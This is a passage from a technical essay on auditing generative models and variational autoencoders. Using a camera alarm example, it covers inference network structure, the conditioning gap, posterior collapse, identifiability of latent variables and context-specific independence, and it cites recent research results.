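| A random draw from the posterior, given the image | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| A random draw from the posterior, given the image and the lighting | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the best guess is "person" only for clear pictures, which are rarer at night. In the last row, the alarm rate stops depending on lighting once the system has a light sensor, because the posterior probability of a person, averaged over daytime images, equals the prior, and the same is true at night. This requires an exact posterior and an alarm that acts on random draws from it, which few people would install. An auditor should draw a second graph for the deployed system, with inferred variables as separate nodes, and use it to check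 whether the alarm depends on lighting.

### Why a factorized posterior cannot represent a collider

Inference runs from the image to its causes, so an obvious inference network reverses the model's arrows, giving Y → T and Y → L. This makes object type and lighting independent given the image. A posterior that treats all latent variables this way is called fully factorized, or mean-field.

The true posterior usually lacks the independence that a factorized posterior assumes. A blob is a person with probability 0.25 by day and 0.5 by night, but a factorized posterior has to use one probability for both.

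The error can be much larger. Suppose object type and lighting are independent coin flips, and a person by night and a cat by day both produce the same grey shape. The other two combinations produce images that identify them. For a grey shape, the exact posterior gives each of the two explanations a probability of one half. If a factorized posterior gives "person" and "night" a probability of 0.5 each, it puts a quarter of its probability on a person by day, who could not have produced this image, and the ELBO falls to minus infinity. The best factorized posterior puts all its probability on one explanation, say a person by night, and its ELBO falls short of $\log p(x)$ by $\ln 2$, or 0.693. A larger network cannot reduce this gap, because the restriction is on the form of its output. An auditor reading that output would see a confident identification of an ambiguous image.

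### Which arrows the inference network needs

Webb, Goliński and colleagues (2017), in *Faithful Inversion of Generative Models for Effective Amortized Inference*, give an algorithm that finds suitable arrows from the model's graph. They call an inference graph faithful if it asserts no independence that the model's graph lacks, and minimal if removing any arrow would make it unfaithful. In its default mode, the algorithm works like this:

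1. Ignore the directions of the model's arrows, and link any two variables that share a child.
2. Choose a latent variable whose latent parents have all been processed. If there are several, take the one that needs the fewest new links in step 3.
3. Make its unprocessed neighbours its parents in the inference graph, and link those neighbours to one another.
4. Mark the variable as processed and repeat until no latent variables are left.

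For the camera, step 1 links T to L because they share the child Y. If the algorithm processes L first, L gets T and Y as parents, and T gets only Y. The inference network then has the form $q(T\mid Y)\,q(L\mid T,Y)$. It can now represent the grey shape by assigning probability one half to a person and setting the lighting to night if the object is a person and day if it is a cat.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on Gaussian models with tree-shaped graphs, in which only the leaves are observed and the exact posterior is known. Networks that only reversed the arrows could not recover the posterior. Connecting every pair of variables is also faithful but slowed learning. In one test, adding 12 or 16 unnecessary arrows to a minimal graph made early learning slower and the final result worse. Webb and colleagues explain that the extra inputs carry no useful information once the network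 has the others, so they act like noise.

They also trained a variational autoencoder with 30 latent variables on handwritten digits, using ten sizes of inference network. The faithful version had a better ELBO than the factorized version at every size. As the networks grew, the gap between the ELBO and the estimated log-probability narrowed for the faithful version but widened for the factorized one.

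The faithful version is of limited use to someone who wants to read the graph. In an ordinary variational autoencoder, all the latent variables share the image as a child, so a faithful inference graph links every pair. For 30 variables that makes 435 links, although the variables are independent in the prior. A diagram that draws the 30 variables as one node hides these links, but the network still has to represent them.

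### Structured recognition

The structured variational autoencoder avoids part of this problem, because message passing carries the prior's dependences into the posterior. *Structured Recognition for Generative Models with Explaining Away* (Yu, Soulat and colleagues, 2022) points out that the original version misses dependences created by the observations. The recognition network in that version outputs a separate potential for each latent variable, so any dependence between them must come from the prior.

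A single sigmoid unit is enough to create a missing link. Let y be a yes-or-no observation, and let the probability of "yes" be the sigmoid of $s=w_1z_1+w_2z_2+b$. Then

$$\log p(y\mid z_1,z_2)=y\,s-\log(1+e^{s})$$

The first term splits into a part for $z_1$ and a part for $z_2$, but the second does not, so the posterior links the two variables even if they are independent in the prior. This is the collider effect again, which statisticians call explaining away.

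In Yu and colleagues' method, the network can output potentials over several latent variables at once. They prove that the best achievable bound is at least as tight as with separate potentials. The size of a joint potential over discrete variables grows exponentially with the number of variables, so when there are many they use a tree of pairwise potentials, which captures only part of the dependence.

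Yu and colleagues compared a time-series version of the new model with a similar model that lacks these links between latent processes. The standardized squared error fell from 0.36 to 0.31 on synthetic data, from 0.35 to 0.27 on recordings from seven scalp electrodes, and from 0.55 to 0.47 on the firing of neurons in rats. The last difference is smaller than the reported spread of about 0.18 over five runs. Neither model received data on the rat's position, but in the session they show in detail, combinations of the new model's latent variables closely followed the animal's distance along the track, while those of the comparison model did not. So the choice of inference network can affect how interpretable the latent variables look.

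### What recent theory adds

A structured posterior is still an approximation, and until recently there was little theory about its error. *Theory and computation for structured variational inference* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies the simplest structure beyond a factorized one, a star in which one root variable is linked to all the others, which are independent given the root. For example, the root might be a camera's brightness setting, and the other variables might be separate unknowns for each of many objects.

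Write the exact posterior density as proportional to $e^{-V(z)}$, with $z_1$ as the root. Sheng and colleagues prove that the best star-shaped approximation $\pi^\star$ to the posterior $\pi$ satisfies, up to a constant they work out,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi)\;\lesssim\;\sum_{i\ge 2}\sum_{j>i}\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial z_i\,\partial z_j}\right)^{2}\right]$$

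The second derivatives measure how strongly pairs of non-root variables interact directly. If these variables interact only through the root, the bound is zero. Strong links between the root and the other variables don't add to the sum, but they do add to the corresponding bound for a factorized posterior.

The theorem assumes that the exact posterior is log-concave, which rules out separate peaks, and that its density curves enough in the direction of the root. A neural decoder guarantees neither condition. The grey shape has two separate explanations, so continuous versions of that example would fall outside the theorem. Sheng and colleagues also cite a result that factorized inference can miss peaks when the posterior is not log-concave, and they leave graphs other than the star to future work.

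Shao, Gu and Yu (2026), in *Structured Nonparametric Variational Inference for Dependent Latent Modeling*, learn the structure of the posterior instead of fixing it in advance. Their method sorts latent variables into groups and treats the groups as independent given the data. Within each group, it fits a flexible joint density using splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. The approximation error shrinks as the number of pieces grows, if the true densities are smooth and the grouping is right.

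An auditor could read from the groups which latent variables the inference network links. But the number of coefficients rises quickly with group size. With ten spline functions per variable, a pair needs 100 coefficients and a group of six needs a million. If a decoder links all the latent variables, as in the autoencoder with 435 links, the correct grouping is a single group, which takes a lot of computation to fit and from which the auditor learns nothing.

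### The conditioning gap

An inference network can also go wrong because it lacks some of the observations. In a state-space model, the posterior of $z_t$ depends on the previous state and on the current and all later observations. In the pendulum video, for example, a later frame helps show how fast the pendulum was moving at time $t$. The inference networks in the VRNN and PlaNet receive no later observations.

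Bayer and colleagues work out what training does to such a network. Let C be the observations it receives and $\bar C$ the ones it lacks. All cases with the same C must share one output q, so training minimizes the average divergence from q to their exact posteriors:

$$\mathbb E_{\bar C\mid C}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z\mid C,\bar C)\big)\Big]=\mathbb E_{q}\Big[\log q(z)-\mathbb E_{\bar C\mid C}\log p(z\mid C,\bar C)\Big]$$

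The right-hand side is smallest when

$$q(z)\propto\exp\Big(\mathbb E_{\bar C\mid C}\big[\log p(z\mid C,\bar C)\big]\Big)$$

This averages the logarithms of the posteriors, which amounts to multiplying the posteriors, whereas the correct posterior given C alone averages the probabilities. The remaining average divergence is the conditioning gap, and it persists even if the network can represent any distribution and training finds the optimum.

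Consider a camera that has seen one frame of what is either a person or a cat. The next frame is equally likely to raise the probability of a person to 99% or leave it at 50%. Given only the first frame, the correct probability is the average, 0.745, but the product formula gives 0.91. The network is overconfident about a frame it hasn't seen because the product gives too much weight to the posterior that almost rules out a cat.

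Bayer and colleagues measured the effect on drone flights, traffic speeds at one point near Seattle, and handwritten digits presented one row at a time. They kept the form of the state-space model fixed and changed what the inference network received. The scores are ELBOs on test data, and higher is better:

| Data | Past and present only | The same, plus a look ahead at the start | Whole sequence |
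|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flights | not tested | 2.13 | 2.41 |
| Traffic speeds | −2.97 | −2.75 | −2.78 |
| Digits, row by row | −98.99 | not tested | −88.45 |

The effect is largest for the digits, where the first rows may fit a 3, an 8, a 9 or a 0. Bayer and colleagues also ran a classifier on 10,000 digits generated by each model. The model trained with whole sequences produced most digits about equally often, but too few fives. The other model got only the frequencies of 1 and 3 right. For traffic, looking seven steps ahead at the start was enough to match the test results from using the whole sequence.

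The gap disappears when the missing observations add no information about the state. This happens if the current observation already reveals the state, or if the dynamics are deterministic and the previous state determines the next. Many simulated environments for reinforcement learning have deterministic dynamics. Bayer and colleagues suspect that this is why several earlier studies found little benefit from conditioning on whole sequences, so results from a simulator may not carry over to a real loading bay.

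A camera in live use has no future frames, so its inference network has to work from past ones. But a network trained on only past frames doesn't give the right posterior given those frames, as the 0.91 shows. One alternative is to train with whole sequences and use a different method for live inference. In their forecasting tests, Bayer and colleagues used a particle filter, which simulates many candidate states and weights them by how well they fit the observations.

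### How poor inference changes the model

The two models generated different digits even though the inference network plays no part in generation. The ELBO penalizes any mismatch between the approximate and exact posteriors, so training can raise the ELBO by making the model's exact posterior easier to approximate, even if the model then fits the data less well.

Turner and Sahani studied this kind of bias before variational autoencoders existed, in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models* (2011). According to Bayer and colleagues, their experiments showed that different assumptions about the approximate posterior lead to solutions with different qualities.

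An extreme example, also from Bayer and colleagues, is small enough to work through. The data x have mean 0 and variance 1. The model draws z from a standard Gaussian and sets x to $az$ plus noise of variance 0.1. The best fit is $a=\sqrt{0.9}$, about 0.95, which gives x exactly the right variance. Now suppose that the inference network receives no input, so all data points share one Gaussian q. For a given a, the best q has mean 0 and variance $1/(1+10a^2)$. Substituting this into the average ELBO leaves

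$$\text{constant}-\tfrac12\log(1+10a^2)$$

which is highest at $a=0$. Training would remove the effect of z on x altogether, although the data call for a strong effect and the graph still shows the arrow.

Real inference networks do receive inputs, so the bias is usually milder, but it can affect numbers an auditor might want to read. Cheema proves in *Understanding Local Linearisation in Variational Gaussian Process State Space Models* that treating the dynamics and the latent states as independent in the posterior leads to excessive bias in the estimated process noise, the randomness added at each step. An auditor who relies on this estimate should ask for the model to be refitted with a richer inference network. If the estimate changes a lot, it partly reflects the inference method.

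### The aggregated posterior

Auditors often collect inferred latent values for a whole data set and look for correlations. The distribution of these values is the aggregated posterior, the average of the network's outputs over the data:

$$\bar q(z)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}q(z\mid x_n)$$

If the data came from the model and inference were exact, this average would approach the prior, because averaging $p(z\mid x)$ over $p(x)$ gives $p(z)$. Latent variables that are independent in the prior would then be independent in the average too. They can become correlated if either condition fails.

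Suppose that people make up 80% of objects by day and 20% by night, contrary to the model, and that every image clearly shows both the object and the lighting. The inference network then assigns all its probability to the correct object and lighting for each image, so no single output contains a correlation. But averaged over all images, the outputs give the combination of "person" and "day" a probability of 0.4, compared with 0.25 in the prior, and the correlation between the two is 0.6.

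Inference errors can have a similar effect even if the data come from the model. For example, a factorized network that always infers a person by night from the grey shape will infer this combination in half of all cases and never infer a cat by day, although each occurs in a quarter of cases. Object type and lighting are therefore correlated in the network's averaged inferences, even though they are independent in the model.

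An auditor can test whether the inference network or the model causes a mismatch with the prior by generating data from the model, running the inference network on them, and averaging its output distributions. If this average differs from the prior, the inference network must be the cause. If the average matches the prior on generated data but not on recorded data, the model's distribution of the data is probably wrong. The model obeys its own graph in both cases.

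The mismatch also affects tests that sample from the prior and inspect the decoded images. In the first example, the prior produces a cat by day in a quarter of samples, but the network infers that combination in only a tenth of real images. An auditor who wants to know how the decoder behaves in use should also sample from the aggregated posterior.

### Posterior collapse

Sometimes a latent variable stops carrying information about the image, which is called posterior collapse. The variable's posterior then equals its prior for every image, and the arrow from the variable to the image remains in the graph but has no effect.

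*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (Wang, Blei and Cunningham, 2023) proves that the exact posterior collapses if and only if the probability of the data, $p(x\mid z)$, is the same for every value of z. Wang, Blei and Cunningham call such a variable non-identifiable, a narrower use of the word than usual, because it concerns only whether z affects the probability of the observed data. Many researchers had blamed collapse on powerful decoders or approximate inference.

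By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to $p(z)\,p(x\mid z)$, so it equals the prior if and only if $p(x\mid z)$ is constant in $z$.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model like Johnson and colleagues' warped mixture and 5,000 data points from two separate clusters. One solution assigns each cluster its own Gaussian. In another, the two Gaussians are identical and a sufficiently flexible decoder maps this single distribution onto both clusters. The two solutions fit the data equally well and have the same graph, but in the second the cluster variable carries no information about the data, so even exact inference could not recover which cluster a point came from.

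Approximate inference can still cause collapse by itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an overly restricted inference network may output the prior even when the exact posterior does not collapse. In the Gaussian example above, the restriction also changed the model, which ended with $a=0$, so the exact posterior collapsed too.

Common remedies for collapse change the training objective or the order in which the networks learn. Wang and colleagues argue that these work by steering training away from settings where z has no effect, so training no longer aims for the best fit to the data. They instead propose a decoder that is one-to-one by construction, so that different values of z always give different distributions of x. This rules out exact collapse, and they report that it reduced collapse more than existing methods on synthetic and real data. But the distribution of x may still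 change very little when z changes, so an auditor still has to measure the effect.

The usual measurement is the average divergence between the network's output and the prior, taken separately for each latent variable. In practice it is close to zero in a collapsed variable, seldom exactly zero. It can mislead in both directions, because it is the sum of two terms:

$$\frac1N\sum_{n}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x_n)\,\|\,p(z)\big)=I_q(x;z)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

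Here $I_q(x;z)$ is the mutual information between the data and the inferred variable, and the other term is the mismatch between the aggregated posterior and the prior. If a network outputs a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.1 for every image, that Gaussian has a divergence of 0.70 from a standard Gaussian prior but contains no information about the image.

A value near zero can come from a fault in either the model or the inference network. The auditor can find out which by changing z and watching the decoder's output. If the output stays the same over the whole range of z, it does not depend on z, despite the arrow in the graph. If the output changes, the decoder uses z and the inference network is failing to infer it.

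If the lighting variable L collapsed in the loading bay model, the graph's guarantee would still hold, but it would be useless. L would not affect the alarm because it would not affect anything, and the scene's actual brightness could enter the model through another latent variable.

Sequence models need a different test, because the prior for $z_t$ depends on the previous state. If the dynamics are nearly deterministic, the previous state predicts $z_t$ well and the divergence at each step is close to zero, even though $z_t$ may contain everything needed to generate the frame. Before concluding that the state has collapsed, an auditor should change it and check whether the current and later frames change.

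## Do the latent variables mean what their names say?

A latent variable may be named "lighting" before training, but training only adjusts the model to give the data high probability. Even exact inference can therefore return a variable that does not represent lighting. The name is reliable only if no other set of latent variables with the same graph would fit the data equally well.

### A rotation that leaves no trace

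Suppose the camera model has two independent latent variables, each a standard Gaussian: the size of the object, $z_1$, and the lighting, $z_2$. (Size replaces object type here because nobody can rotate a category.) A flexible decoder turns them into an image. Now define two new variables:

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

This turns the axes by 45 degrees. The joint density of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is proportional to $e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation does not change that distance, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are again independent standard Gaussians. A second decoder can undo the rotation and then apply the first decoder. The two models have the same graph, and each image has the same probability under both, so we cannot tell them apart with any amount of data.

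If the second model's $u_2$ is labeled "lighting", an auditor who raises it by one unit brightens the scene by 0.71 but also shrinks the object by 0.71. The same construction works with any other rotation angle, including one that grows with distance from the origin, which mixes the two variables nonlinearly.

Training on the ELBO can happen to favor the original axes over rotated ones. Suppose that, given an image, the exact posterior has variance 0.1 for size and 0.5 for lighting, with no correlation. The same posterior is correlated in the rotated variables, so the ELBO with a factorized inference network is 0.29 lower there, and training would favor the original axes. But training would favor any pair of axes along which the inference errors are uncorrelated, and these need not be size and lighting.

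### The impossibility results

The problem is older than variational autoencoders. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from recordings that mix them, such as several voices picked up by several microphones. If the mixing is linear and the sources are not Gaussian, the data determine the sources up to their order and scale. In 1999, Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that with nonlinear mixing, independence alone leaves infinitely many solutions. The same ambiguity affects variational autoencoders, because a neural decoder mixes the latent variables nonlinearly.

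Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result for learned latent variables in 2019. They then trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets to see whether existing methods avoided the problem in practice. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and without labels there seemed to be no reliable way to pick the models that had separated the factors. An auditor who has checked what "lighting" means in one training run therefore can't assume it means the same in the next.

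Later theorems restore identifiability by adding assumptions, and each specifies what remains undetermined. If the latent variables are identifiable up to an affine map, those of any two models that fit the data are related by $z'=Az+b$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. Each learned coordinate may still be a weighted sum of all the true ones. Under the stronger condition of identifiability up to permutation and scaling, each learned coordinate matches one true coordinate, but the order, units and sign are unknown.

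### Conditions that exclude the rotation

One remedy is to record an extra variable that affects the distribution of the latent variables. Suppose we record whether it is day or night, and lighting has a standard deviation of 2 by day and 1 by night, while size always has a standard deviation of 1. The rotated variables are still independent by night, but they have a correlation of 0.6 by day, so a model that requires independence at both times excludes the rotation. It would not exclude the rotation if only the average lighting changed, or if both standard deviations doubled by day. Khemakhem and colleagues used this idea in the identifiable variational autoencoder, or iVAE, in 2020.

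Kivva and colleagues showed in 2022 that a restricted decoder can replace the recorded variable. Their latent variables come from a mixture of Gaussians, and the decoder is piecewise linear, as a network with ReLU activations is. The decoder must also be almost one-to-one, so that few images can come from more than one setting of the latent variables. In a region where two such decoders are both linear and one-to-one, an affine map connects their latent variables. Gaussian mixtures that agree on a small region agree everywhere, so the same map connects the whole distributions. Narrowing this map to permutation and scaling requires at least two clusters, in place of day and night, whose variances differ by a different ratio for each coordinate.

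Time can help too. Let size keep 0.9 of its value from one frame to the next and lighting 0.2, plus noise. For the rotated variables, the transition matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.55&-0.35\\-0.35&0.55\end{pmatrix}$$

so each one now depends on the previous values of both. A model in which every latent variable has its own separate dynamics excludes the rotation. If both variables kept 0.9 of their value, the rotated matrix would be diagonal and the rotation would survive.

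### How a missing arrow can fix a variable

In the last example, the true variables need two arrows between frames and the rotated ones need four. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle et al., 2021) builds a general method on this observation. Its model has one graph of how latent variables influence each other over time and another of how recorded actions influence them. Under the paper's other assumptions, any model that fits the data has at least the arrows of the true graph, up to reordering the variables. If the learned graph also has no more arrows than the true one, it must be the true graph with its variables reordered. The latent variables are then identifiable up to permutation, provided the true graph meets a further criterion. In practice, training penalizes arrows to encourage a sparse graph.

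The camera model's missing arrow from lighting to alarm rules out the 45-degree rotation in the same way. Suppose the alarm's log-odds are $2z_1$, so that they depend only on size. In the rotated variables, the log-odds are $\sqrt2\,(u_1-u_2)$, so both variables would need an arrow to the alarm.

The variable called "size" alone has to determine the alarm probability, so it can't contain any lighting. If the graph also makes the two variables independent, the only continuous one-to-one change to them that remains possible is reversing a sign. If the graph instead has an arrow from size to lighting, "size" still contains no lighting, but the model can use $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ as its "lighting" variable. And if lighting consists of two Gaussian numbers, brightness and color, the model can rotate those two into each other, because neither affects the alarm. Recording the position of a dimmer switch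 that changes only the brightness would help to separate them.

*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle et al., 2024) studies partial results like these and also gives a graphical criterion for complete separation.

The existing arrows must have real effects, since an alarm that never sounds rules out no mixing of the variables. More importantly, the missing arrow must also be absent from the process that generated the data. Suppose the recorded alarms came from an old device that responds to size minus lighting. A model without the arrow can still fit the data perfectly by using $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$ as "size" and $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ as "lighting". The variable named "lighting" then has no effect on the alarm, as the graph requires, but the actual lighting in the building does, so an auditor who relied on the name would wrongly certify that lighting does not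 affect the alarm.

### Switching models

Two papers from 2026 apply these ideas to models that switch between regimes, like Johnson and colleagues' model of mouse behavior. Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies*, let the latent vector depend on several earlier ones. The regime sequence can follow any distribution, but it doesn't respond to the latent vector. Their result has three parts:

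- The data determine the number of regimes and the transition function of each, up to the order of the regimes, if the functions are distinct and analytic. Analytic functions are so smooth that two of them can't agree on a whole region without agreeing everywhere.
- With an almost one-to-one, piecewise linear decoder and observation noise of a known distribution, the latent variables are identifiable up to an affine map.
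- They are identifiable up to permutation, scaling and a shift if their noise is also independent and two regimes have a different noise ratio for each coordinate.

With the stronger result, the data also determine which latent variables influence which others in each regime, as long as the noise is additive, there are no effects within a single time step, and every arrow in the graph represents an actual influence.

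*End-to-End Identifiable and Consistent Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) adds the arrow that the mouse model lacked, from the latent position to the next regime. The decoder can be any invertible function of the latent variables and some extra noise. Because the decoder is so flexible, the theorem needs more assumptions about the dynamics. It also shows that the number of latent dimensions can be recovered, as can the number of regimes if the switching probabilities are analytic.

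The last step, from an affine map to permutation and scaling, again relies on noise ratios. If three coordinates have standard deviations of 1, ½ and ¼ in one regime and 1, ¼ and ½ in another, the ratios are 1, 2 and ½, which all differ, so this pair of regimes is enough. With ratios of 1, 1 and 2, the first two coordinates could still mix with each other, but another pair of regimes with ratios of 1, 2 and 2 would separate them. Different pairs can therefore separate different coordinates, which matters when there are many coordinates.

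### Could an auditor check the assumptions?

Most of the assumptions behind the recurrent result concern properties of the trained networks that an auditor can look up or compute:

| Assumption | How to check it on the trained model |
|---|---|
| The decoder is invertible | Read the architecture |
| Transition means are analytic, and the noise is independent across coordinates | Read the activation functions and the form of the covariance |
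| In some region, every regime is more likely to continue than to end | Evaluate the switching network there |
| Histories ending at the same point can each point clearly to a different regime | Search for such histories |
| Each regime has a coordinate where no other regime has more noise | Compare the variances |
| In at least one regime, small changes of state change the next mean distinguishably | Compute one determinant |
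| Noise ratios tell every pair of coordinates apart | Compare the ratios |

The assumption about histories is the hardest to check. Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues illustrate it with a single latent variable and three regimes that follow shifted cosine curves. If the histories end at 1, the right regime makes the last step at least 148 times as likely as any other regime does. If they end at 0.5, the factor for the least distinct regime is only about 2, and one step is not enough. The theorem needs only one suitable endpoint, so finding one shows that the assumption holds. Failing to find one doesn't show that the assumption is false, and a search could easily fail in a model with twenty latent dimensions. The researchers describe this assumption and the one about regimes continuing as "less interpretable" than the rest.

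All these checks are limited because the theorems apply to two models that both satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data distribution. To conclude that the trained variables match the real ones, an auditor has to assume that the real process satisfies the assumptions and that training found a model with the right distribution. For example, an auditor can confirm from the code that a decoder is piecewise linear, but not that the real process that generates the images is.

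### What the experiments recovered

Such experiments are usually scored by the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each learned variable with a true one and averages the correlations. The score is 1 if the variables are recovered perfectly up to order and linear scale. The 45-degree rotation would score 0.71. A weaker version first applies the best affine map between the learned and true variables.

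Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues trained their variational autoencoder on six kinds of synthetic data with three or five latent variables. The weak score was nearly perfect for all six. The strong score fell when the noise was the same in all regimes, as the theory predicts. It also fell for the data with more latent variables and longer memory, even though their noise met the conditions for full recovery, so training may miss the right answer even when it is unique.

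Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues show how much the inference method matters. On data with ten latent variables, ten observed ones and four regimes, they compared four types of approximate posterior with their own method, which inverts the decoder and so computes the exact likelihood. The regime score measures how accurately a method labels the time steps:

| Inference | Latent variables | Regimes |
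|---|---|---|
| Separate posterior for each frame | 0.621 | 0.995 |
| The same, with a tighter bound | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Recurrent network | 0.622 | 0.990 |
| Recurrent network that also infers the regimes | 0.629 | 0.757 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.977 | 0.993 |

The first three methods labelled the regimes almost perfectly but scored worse on the latent variables than the undetectable rotation would. Verifying the regimes would therefore have given an auditor no reason to trust the continuous latent variables. The variational methods did better with three or five latent variables, or with five times as many observed variables as latent ones. The data also suited the theory, because the researchers redrew any data set whose noise ratios were too similar.

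The extra arrow, from position to regime, improved results on videos of a ball bouncing in a box, with one regime for each of four diagonal directions. With the arrow, the exact method scored 1.000 for the regimes in the observed frames and 0.932 for those it predicted over the next 36. Without it, the scores were 0.867 and 0.362, because the model couldn't represent that walls cause the turns. But an older variational model with the same arrow scored 0.998 and 0.913 with no identifiability theory behind it, so a good result for regimes does not depend on having the theorem.

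Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues fitted their model to ten years of prices for 100 American stocks from ten sectors. They gave it eleven latent variables, intending one for each sector and one for the whole market. On daily returns, several variables affected the same sector and some did almost nothing. On prices, one variable matched real estate, two matched health care, and two behaved like market-wide factors, while technology was spread over several. The researchers attribute the difference to the noise ratios, which are more even for returns. That fits the theory, although the evidence is a visual pattern in one data set. With either returns or prices, an auditor who relied on the eleven names in the design document would have been wrong about most of the variables.

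### Labels as an anchor

Labels can tie a variable to its name more directly. If a light meter records the true lighting for some of the training images, the training objective can penalize the squared difference between the reading and the latent variable. With standardized readings, the average penalty per labelled image would be 0.59 for the 45-degree rotation and zero for the correct variable.

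The neutron-star model mentioned earlier does this for two of its three latent variables. Its data are curves that relate pressure to energy density inside a star, and each comes with two known quantities: the greatest mass such a star can have, and the radius of a star with 1.4 times the mass of the Sun. The loss is, up to constants,

$$\frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{2\sigma_x^2}+\frac{\lVert y-z_s\rVert^2}{2\sigma_y^2}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_v\mid x)\,\|\,p(z_v)\big)$$

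where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction, y holds the two known quantities, $z_s$ the supervised variables and $z_v$ the free one. The supervised variables have no noise and a flat prior, so only the free variable carries an information penalty. Training thus has a reason to leave mass and radius out of the free variable, though nothing forbids it from storing them there too.

*Data-Driven Generation of Neutron Star Equations of State Using Variational Autoencoders* also checks the decoder's output. It solves the equations for a star's structure using the reconstructed curves, then compares the resulting mass and radius with the true values, and finds an average error of about 0.15%. This is better evidence than a match between label and latent variable alone, because it shows that the information survives decoding. Two of the variables' names were part of the training objective. The third variable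 was left free and described afterwards, when varying it showed that it controlled the region near the boundary between crust and core, so its name is an interpretation.

Labels determine what a variable means only for the kinds of cases they cover. If every bright training image was taken at noon, a variable that tracks the time of day may fit the light-meter readings as well as one that tracks brightness. The two would differ only in cases such as a floodlit scene at midnight. Even with correct labels, the variable can also encode other information, which the next section discusses.

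### From a fixed variable to a name

Without labels, even the strongest of these theorems can't establish which coordinate represents the lighting or whether higher values mean brighter light, though it can establish that one coordinate tracks one real factor. To find out the rest, researchers have to compare the coordinates with a measurement, as Zhao and Linderman could do for the pendulum because they knew its true velocity.

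Identifiability greatly reduces the number of light-meter readings an auditor needs for that comparison. If ten latent variables are identifiable up to permutation, scaling and a shift, the auditor has to find the one that tracks the light level and estimate a scale and an offset. If they are identifiable only up to an affine map, the auditor has to estimate ten weights and an offset. Without identifiability, the light level may be any nonlinear function of all ten variables, and a few dozen readings won't determine that function. The auditor has to repeat the comparison after every retraining, because the order of the variables can change.

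Some findings do not depend on what the latent variables are called. For example, Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues fitted a model with 15 regimes directly to recordings from a monkey's visual cortex. On test data, the model used eight regimes while the monkey was awake and switched between them about 22 times a second. Under anaesthesia, it used five and switched about 18 times a second.

A variable can also be identifiable without matching any concept that people already have a name for. For satellite data on African vegetation, the researchers set the number of regimes to four, one for each season. The model fitted to the whole continent found three that recurred each year: March to May, June to August, and September to February. The recurrent model, fitted with 16 regimes to hip-hop videos, found some that its designers describe as "move up" and "move down". They warn against treating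 regimes inferred from human behavior as definitive labels until an expert has validated them.

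## How much can a single neural conditional hide?

The graph limits which inputs a conditional receives, but it does not limit what the network computes from them. Two trained decoders for the loading bay might have the same two arrows, from object type and lighting to the image, even though one produces a realistic scene and the other adds a bright square to the corner of every image of a cat at night.

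### Decoders that can ignore their latent variables

So far, the camera's decoder has drawn the pixels independently, given the object and the lighting. An autoregressive decoder instead generates the image one pixel at a time, and each pixel can depend on all the earlier ones:

$$p(x\mid z)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid z,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Any distribution over images factors this way even without z, so a strong enough network can reproduce the data without using its latent variables.

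As Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, point out, ignoring z can be the best solution and not merely a failure of training. They treat the negative ELBO as the average cost of storing an image, which cannot fall below

$$H(\text{data})+\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x))\big]$$

where $H(\text{data})$ is the entropy of the images. The second term is the cost of inexact inference. It disappears if z has no effect, because the inference network then only has to output the prior. A decoder that can model the images alone therefore has a reason to do so, and the result is posterior collapse.

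A weaker decoder models what it can predict from nearby pixels and leaves the rest to z. Chen and colleagues use this to control what z contains, by letting each pixel depend only on a small window of earlier pixels around it. The window is large enough to capture texture, but an object's shape extends beyond it and has to come from z. In effect, this removes arrows between distant pixels inside the image node, so an auditor should ask for the pixel-level graph too. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) objects that such limits waste the decoder's strength, and proposes a training setup in which using the latent variables is always better in theory, however expressive the decoder is.

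### Independences that hold only for some values

In the earlier numerical version of the camera, a person and a cat are equally likely to produce a blob at night, but not by day. The image is therefore independent of the object type at night. The graph can't show this, because it needs the arrow from object type to image for the daytime.

*Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues, 2013) shows how to find such independences from regularities in the conditional tables. We fix the context, delete the arrows that have no effect in it, and apply d-separation to what remains. At night, this leaves no path between the image and the alarm, which is why the alarm rate was 0.50 for both blobs and clear pictures. *Contextual Weak Independence in Bayesian Networks* (2013) describes another option, which is to draw a separate graph for each context.

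An auditor still has to find the contexts, and this can be slow, unlike checking d-separation. *Context-Specific Likelihood Weighting* (2021) notes that checking an arbitrary context-specific independence is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. With neural conditionals, the auditor also has to decide how small a difference to ignore, because a trained decoder might give blob probabilities of 0.600 and 0.603 instead of two equal entries.

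A rare context can also contain a dependence the auditor would want to know about. Suppose the alarm network also receives a four-digit delivery code, and for one of the 10,000 possible codes it stays silent whatever the object is. A network that uses the code properly would have the same graph.

### What a concept score carries besides the concept

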